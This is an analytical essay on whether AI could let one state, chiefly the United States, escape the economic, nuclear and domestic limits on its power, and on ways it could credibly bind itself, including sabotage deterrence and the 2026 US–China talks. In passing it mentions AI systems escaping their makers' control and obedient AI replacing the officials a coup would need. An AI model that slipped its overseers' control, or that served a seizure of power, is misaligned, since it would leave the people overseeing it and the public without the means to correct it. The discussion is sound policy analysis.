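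Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, a modest lead faded, and in others it grew until the leader's income was a hundred times the follower's. Both outcomes were common enough to take seriously. Followers did much better if they responded while the gap was small. They could still disrupt a lead based on use and investment, but could do little about one based on self-improving AI once it was well established.

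The simulations show what would make a lead permanent, but they don't estimate how likely that is. They also assume that AGI works reliably and stays under control. A leader whose systems failed badly might lose its lead regardless of how fast its rivals were copying it.

Evidence so far suggests that rivals are keeping up in AI. Estimates of how far the best Chinese models lag behind American ones range from two to six and a half months. These estimates can miss models that companies keep to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos. They also measure the gap between models, which may be much smaller or larger than the gap in what each country can do with them.

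A lag of six and a half months could still matter a great deal if growth sped up. If two countries are identical except that one is six and a half months behind, the leader's economy is less than 2 percent larger when both grow at 3 percent a year. It is 46 percent larger when output doubles every year, and about 90 times as large when output doubles every month. The current lag is therefore weak evidence against Davidson's scenario, because the same lag would give the leader a much larger advantage in the fast-growing economy he describes.

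### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A large economy does not by itself let a country dominate one that has nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States still can't dictate to either because both could inflict terrible damage on it. He thinks that even explosive economic growth would give a country only limited power over nuclear-armed states while nuclear deterrence lasts. Davidson's model leaves out military questions, so it doesn't account for this deterrence.

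Nuclear deterrence depends mainly on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. Countries protect it by hiding missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. Some people, including Aschenbrenner in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, think superintelligence could overcome this capability. Rendall and colleagues describe the worry that AI might find the submarines and launchers so the attacker could destroy them first, or help build a missile defence that lets nothing through.

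The attacker would have to be almost perfect at stopping retaliation. Suppose its rival has 100 warheads it could retaliate with, and the attacker has the same independent chance of stopping each one.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Warheads that get through, on average | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even in the last row, the attacker has about a one in ten chance of losing at least one city. It could improve its odds by combining methods. If it destroyed 95 percent of the warheads before launch and intercepted 95 percent of the rest, it would have a 78 percent chance of stopping them all. But these odds assume that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'. In practice, a breakthrough in tracking submarines might expose a whole fleet, and a single flaw in a missile defence might let every missile through.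 The attacker couldn't test the complete system against a real retaliation before relying on it.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, distinguish two kinds of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could win any conflict short of nuclear war, for example with cyberattacks and drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation, so it would no longer have to fear any other state.

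Subnuclear dominance, which leaves other states' nuclear deterrents intact, would be much easier to achieve and would still extend to most countries. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and America's allies rely on its nuclear protection, which doesn't protect them from the United States itself. AI probably can't disarm Russia, but that gives countries like Brazil and Indonesia little reassurance. Their protection from strong states has mostly come from other limits, including the lives and money it takes to occupy a country whose people fight back, as the Americans found in Vietnam and Iraq.

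The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will give any state a strategic monopoly. Rendall and colleagues report that, in a chapter of RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to gain one and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A threatened country can take some simple countermeasures, such as building more missiles, adding decoys, or moving its launchers more often, as soon as it sees a rival pulling ahead. AI could help it do these things too, so some advances might make nuclear forces safer from attack.

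Fearon also objects to arguments that rely on superintelligence, because nobody can usefully define something assumed to be beyond what we can now conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that being hard to conceive of doesn't make a threat improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. They compare people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

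This is a fair reply to anyone who is sure that deterrence will survive, but it isn't evidence that deterrence will fail. We know that submarines can hide today, and we can only speculate about what would change that. Retaliation also doesn't have to be certain to deter an attack. If a leading state believes it has a 90 percent chance of disarming China, the other 10 percent should still deter any government that cares about its cities.

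Deterrence can also become more dangerous without failing. A country that feared losing its missiles in a surprise attack might be quicker to launch them in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken. It might also threaten to sabotage the leading state's AI projects before they made such an attack possible. Deterrence would then still limit the leading state's power, but with a higher risk of war for everyone.

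### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Governments also need people at home to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized control of Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle went on the radio and asked the army not to obey them. Many conscripts heard him and refused to cooperate with the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days. Refusal can fail, and soldiers have obeyed many terrible orders, but a ruler who needs thousands of people to carry out orders has to worry about what they will accept.

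AI could reduce the number of people a ruler needs. Forethought describes how a group that had seized power could gain unprecedented control by having obedient AI systems run the government and much of the economy. In his work on AI-enabled coups, Davidson argues that people who want to seize power have always needed helpers, who could refuse or warn someone. If AI could replace those helpers, a small group at the top of a government or company might no longer need anyone else's agreement.

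Automation would affect a dominant state's behaviour abroad even without a coup. Voters tend to turn against a war when their own soldiers are dying in it. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it did not need approval to continue its part in the bombing of Libya, partly because American forces faced little danger there. If drones did most of the fighting and occupying, a hegemon could start more wars without losing support at home. Fewer American deaths would be good, but foreigners would lose some of the protection they get from voters' reluctance to see their own soldiers die.

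AI may also weaken the limit that the need for taxes places on a government. Governments that depend on the income of millions of workers have a reason to keep them reasonably content and productive. If most income came from data centres and robots, a government could rely on a few large companies for revenue, much as some states rely on oil. Political scientists disagree about how much oil wealth protects autocrats, and Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and remains one. So AI revenue might do little harm in a country with strong institutions but more in one with weak institutions.

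Better AI would not automatically remove the limits on a dominant state. People decide whether a military AI system refuses unlawful orders, who can change its instructions, and whether courts and legislators can inspect it. An AI system might be more reliable than frightened young conscripts at refusing to fire on a crowd. Elections would also still exist, and for a long time machines would need people to repair and power them.

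Foreigners can't rely much on these protections, though. Even a system that strictly obeyed American law could do many things abroad that the law forbids at home.

### Limits that fall together, and new ones

Losing one of these limits could weaken others. Davidson doubts that the United States would block the spread of its technology, partly because its companies want to sell and partly because many Americans would object to making the world poorer to dominate it. A government that no longer needed those companies or citizens could ignore them. Without these domestic limits, it could more easily stop other countries from catching up, and a much larger economy could then pay for a more serious attempt to defeat nuclear deterrence.

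AI could also create new problems for a dominant state. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI might change the balance of power between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and more productive capacity;
- greater influence over what people around the world read and believe;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems stop doing what their makers want;
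- political effects that follow from all of this.

The second is influence over what people abroad believe, which earlier hegemons had only in part. Britain and the United States had newspapers, broadcasters and film studios, but foreigners could usually tell where these came from. If people in many countries rely on one country's AI for news and advice, its government might influence them in ways that are harder to notice. Users could still switch to another country's system if they became suspicious.

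A country could lose power if it lost control of its AI systems or if they took its workers' jobs. The state furthest ahead would probably be the first to face both problems. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion these effects on society, because it thinks they could damage social cohesion at home and abroad. But even if losing control of an AI system weakened the hegemon, that wouldn't reassure other countries, since the system might harm them too.

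The evidence differs for each limit:

| Limit | How it worked | What AI could change | Strength of the evidence that AI would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' growth and copying | Latecomers adopted the leader's technology and caught up | The largest economy might grow fastest, and a lead in AI might widen itself | Weak to moderate. Models show that it is possible, but Chinese developers are only months behind |
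| Need for allies and trade | The leader depended on foreign goods, money and support | AI and robots might replace foreign suppliers, and the leader might pass half of world output | Weak. It requires growth far faster than any on record |
| Nuclear deterrence | A rival could retaliate after a surprise attack | AI might find hidden missiles or intercept them all | Weak and mostly speculative. Simple countermeasures exist, though most countries have no nuclear weapons |
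| Need for soldiers and officials | People could refuse, resign or warn others | Obedient machines might replace them | Moderate. Drones already make war less costly for the side that uses them, but no state has automated most of its army or government |
| Need for taxpayers | Governments had to keep workers productive and fairly content | A few AI companies might supply most of the revenue | Weak. The closest comparison is with oil states, and scholars disagree about those |

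## Whether a dominant AI state could bind itself

If AI removed the limits on a dominant state, other countries would have little to rely on except its promises. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make such promises believable. They want the United States to commit, before it has a decisive strategic advantage, not to "trample" other countries, by which they mean threatening those countries' survival.

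Their argument appeals to American self-interest. If China expected the United States to trample it, it might attack first, and the war would probably do great damage even to the winner. This is a reason to reassure powerful rivals, but not Brazil or Denmark, which couldn't start such a war. The promise would also leave the United States free to impose tariffs or cut off access to AI models, since neither usually threatens a country's survival.

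### Why early promises are hard to believe

Suppose the United States promises to respect China's sovereignty, and would lose 10 units' worth of trust and trade by breaking the promise. Once it has a decisive advantage, it could gain 100 by using it against China. A government that wanted those gains would break the promise, for a net gain of 90. It would also willingly make the promise in the first place, because doing so requires no immediate sacrifice and might stop China from attacking in the meantime. Aggressive and restrained governments would therefore make the same promise, so it would reassure nobody. In Patell and Guest's model, a promise like this works only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain, or 100 in this example.

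They call this the power shift problem. AI could make it worse by raising the gains from dominance and shrinking the penalty. A state that no longer needs trade or allies loses little when other countries turn against it.

The type shift problem is that a state's aims may change. New leaders may take office, or the same leaders may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Suppose China would lose 20 from a war now and 100 from being trampled later. If the penalty is too small to restrain an aggressive American government, China should hold off only if it thinks the chance of facing one is 20 percent or less. With a penalty of 100, a change of leaders wouldn't matter unless the new ones valued dominance even more highly.

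### Four kinds of costly signal

A state can try to make its promise more believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek:

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public promise that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
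| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it keeps the promise | A deposit that it loses if it attacks |

Sunk costs can't show whether a government is restrained or aggressive. Suppose either kind of government expects China to start a war unless it pays for a signal, and would lose 20 in that war. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 120, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 100 from dominance. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore deter the restrained one too. Instalment costs have the same weakness, since the state pays them whether or not it keeps its word.

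Tying hands is better in principle because a government is penalized only if it breaks its promise. But American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if they think the United States gained from it. Other governments usually punish a government that breaks a promise by refusing to deal with it later, which would matter less to a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a country might prefer being rich and admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they think this penalty probably wouldn't be enough to make the promise believable by itself.

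Reducible costs, such as a deposit the state would forfeit if it broke its word, look more promising to them. A deposit doesn't depend on voters or allies caring about a broken promise, but it would have to be worth at least as much to the state as dominance.

### Removing the option

The United States could also try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. One version would keep AI systems from having dangerous abilities, such as the ability to design weapons that could defeat every other military. Another would leave the abilities in place but make the systems refuse to use them, even when the American government asked.

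If China were confident that such a guarantee worked, it would have no reason to fear the United States on this account. But nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and whoever controls a model can cheaply retrain it not to refuse. China would have to check that every system it knew about complied and that no secret ones existed, which might mean tracking most of the large computing centres in the United States. Even a system that complied might make scientific discoveries that people could later turn into weapons.

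Each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. This might make the guarantee last, but it would be dangerous if the original rules contained a mistake, because developers may need to correct it by changing an AI system's goals.

A more modest proposal is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how they want their models to behave. Developers train their models to follow these documents. The United States has already promised in the United Nations Charter to respect other countries' sovereignty, so this would apply an existing promise to new technology. Patell and Guest think it would be a useful signal even if officials could easily get round it. But it wouldn't restrain a government that wants to rewrite the specification.

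Special hardware in AI chips could limit what people can do with them. It might be harder to get around, but developing it might take several years.

### Limits inside the American government

Patell and Guest also suggest changes to how the American government works. The president could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint. Agencies could adopt written rules for using AI. These would require an audit if anyone removes a model's safeguards, and a public process for changing the model's specification. Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programmes. The defence secretary can restrict reports on some of these programmes to a few senior members and staff of the defence and intelligence committees, and Patell and Guest would end that power for weapons developed with AI.

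The most important changes would concern the decision to attack. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have bombed Libya, Syria and Iran without its approval, arguing that they didn't need it. Patell and Guest would require the president at least to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. They warn that much would depend on the wording. A 2014 bill, which Congress never passed, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to. That definition wouldn't cover an attack in which no soldiers took part and an AI system disabled a country's defences in an afternoon, as one could.

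Covert action needs separate rules. The president normally has to inform the intelligence committees before it begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight congressional leaders or delay the report. Patell and Guest would set a firm deadline for delayed reports and require the president to tell more committees about operations that amount to using force.

These laws would help more with the type shift problem than with the power shift problem. A new president couldn't repeal them alone, so a change of government would have less effect on policy. But they wouldn't make dominance less valuable, and Congress might want its benefits too. Some changes could also alarm China. If the Pentagon suddenly announced rules for weapons designed by AI, Chinese officials might conclude that it was about to have such weapons.

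### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest then consider three more speculative mechanisms, which they admit are far outside normal national security policy. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of these today, and they are not sure that it should.

The first is escrow, a deposit held by a third party. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked someone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Nobody would have to decide when to return the deposit, since the United States could use the chips all along. But the right amount is hard to set. If the chips were worth 10 percent of American output and output then doubled every year, the same chips would be worth only 1.25 percent of it after three years. The United States could add more chips as its economy grew, or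 hand over things that AI can't make more abundant. Patell and Guest give the example of prized historical artefacts, but a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to get back even the original Declaration of Independence. A dominant state might also take its deposit back by force, unless the custodian destroyed it first.

The second mechanism, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1986, is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Such weapons would have to make up most of the American arsenal to reassure anybody, and China would need to check that nobody had tampered with them. The United States might also fake an attack to unlock them, and China might hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler restriction, such as disabling a missile if it enters Chinese airspace, would be harder to fool because it depends only on the missile's location.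 But it would also stop the United States from retaliating against a Chinese attack.

The third is an automatic penalty, such as cutting the power to military data centres if credible evidence shows that the United States struck first. A false alarm could disable the country's defences even though it had done nothing wrong. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. Even an automatic penalty can therefore depend on governments being willing to enforce it.

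### How a rival's uncertainty helps

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it very difficult to make a believable promise of restraint if China were sure that the Americans were about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. Enough political effort and technical progress might still make such a promise possible. But they think China is more likely to be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would be used against China. That uncertainty makes restraint easier to demonstrate, because China wouldn't need complete reassurance to decide against a war.

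Suppose again that China would lose 20 from war and 100 from being trampled. If China is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, it should wait only if it puts the chance of American aggression at 20 percent or less. Now suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that the advantage is possible and, if so, a 50 percent chance that the Americans will get it. The United States then has a 25 percent chance of gaining the advantage, so China should wait even if it puts the chance of aggression as high as 80 percent. China might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would only have to last until then.

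This is a good argument that modest measures could prevent a war, which would benefit almost everyone. But it doesn't show that the United States would be restrained if it became dominant. If China holds off because it doubts that anyone can gain a decisive advantage, those doubts won't protect it if the United States does gain one. China would also become less uncertain as the United States came closer to dominance, so the reassurance might wear off when China most needed it.

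### Preventing dominance by threatening sabotage

Because promises of restraint are hard to trust, some people would rather prevent any state from becoming dominant. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can do this by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

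A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. If the project looked like a bid for dominance, the state's agents or hackers could secretly sabotage the AI's training. The state could then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or nearby power plants, then fire missiles at them, and finally threaten other targets. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this deterrence already exists, because nobody can reliably defend a large data centre. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

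This proposal's greatest strength is that it doesn't depend on the leading state's character. It would restrain an aggressive American government as much as a decent one, as long as China could carry out its threats.

The main objection is that a state could attack a harmless project by mistake. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which responds to an attack, sabotage would be based on a guess about what a rival's computers might produce. Suppose 5 of 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and an intelligence agency judges each project correctly 90 percent of the time. On average, it will flag 4.5 of the dangerous projects and 9.5 of the harmless ones. About two thirds of the projects it flags will be harmless, and attacking any of them could start a war.

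Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to reduce this danger. Governments could make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of attack, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them. These precautions are sensible, but the inspections would require a good deal of trust. The system also mainly protects countries with capable spies and hackers. A country such as Indonesia would have to hope that China and the United States kept each other in check and didn't agree to dominate everyone else.

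### A joint project or agreed limits

Many countries could also build advanced AI together. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that more than twenty countries run jointly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the Baruch Plan for atomic energy. A joint project is attractive because no single government would own the most powerful system, and scientists from many countries would know what the project was building.

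But a joint project also concentrates power, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a form of monopoly. If ten members decided by majority vote, six could use the system against the other four. Giving each member a veto would prevent this, but one member could then block even an urgent safety measure. The country hosting the data centres might also seize them. If the project had no rival, nobody outside it could do much about any of this. Members could reduce the risk by spreading the computers across several countries and requiring every host country to approve certain uses. Even then, countries outside the project could be dominated by a group of states instead of one.

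Agreed limits on development would avoid creating such a powerful body. Governments might promise not to train systems beyond a certain level of ability, or to stop when tests show that a system can do something dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail, because armies want these abilities and no government could be sure that the others had stopped. Verification is the main difficulty because, as with a foreclosure guarantee, inspectors would have to check the known projects and also show that there were no secret ones.

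This is a serious objection to a treaty without inspections, but a weaker one to a treaty with them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want inspections to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. They suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a data centre's code and report only whether it complied, keeping its secrets safe. If this worked, governments could use the same inspectors to enforce a limit. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that states will accept inspectors only if they fear sabotage. They may be right, but then the threat of sabotage is a way to get states to agree to limits rather than an alternative to agreed limits.

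### What governments did in late 2026

An arrangement binds a government if it would still hold after the government wanted to break it. American laws can bind a president as long as Congress and the courts enforce them. Chips under another country's control would bind the United States if losing them would hurt it more than attacking could help it. Agreed limits would bind it if inspectors could detect cheating and a rival could respond in time. Threats of sabotage would bind it as long as the rival could carry them out. A joint project would bind a member that couldn't take it over or build its own system. Diplomatic assurances and model specifications that officials can rewrite would not bind a government.

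The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, doesn't bind the government either. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, it is voluntary and asks companies for four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor what their models can do during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
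- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or require one method of testing. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Outside audits could still make AI safer for everyone. But the accord's duties fall on companies, and the duty to make sure that models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways" wouldn't cover an attack that the American government intended.

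The talks between the United States and China come closer to what Patell and Guest have in mind. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, they agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, though Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The alert system could help if a data centre failed by accident and its owner suspected sabotage, but neither measure limits what either country may build.

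Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. That is broader than the agreement Joe Biden and Xi reached two years earlier, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

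If both governments kept this agreement, it would preserve part of an old limit on rulers, since a person asked to approve an attack might refuse. But one obedient official's approval would satisfy it, and Bessent described no way to check that either side was complying. The agreement also wouldn't stop a human from ordering AI systems to disarm another country.

Trump had long argued that regulation would help China, but the day after the meeting he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. In the same appearance, he said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which is nearly the opposite of leaving chips in another country as a deposit. Three days before the Shenzhen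 meeting, his Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Rules letting each government inspect the other's largest data centres would be a first step toward guardrails that bind both, but neither has publicly offered to accept such rules.
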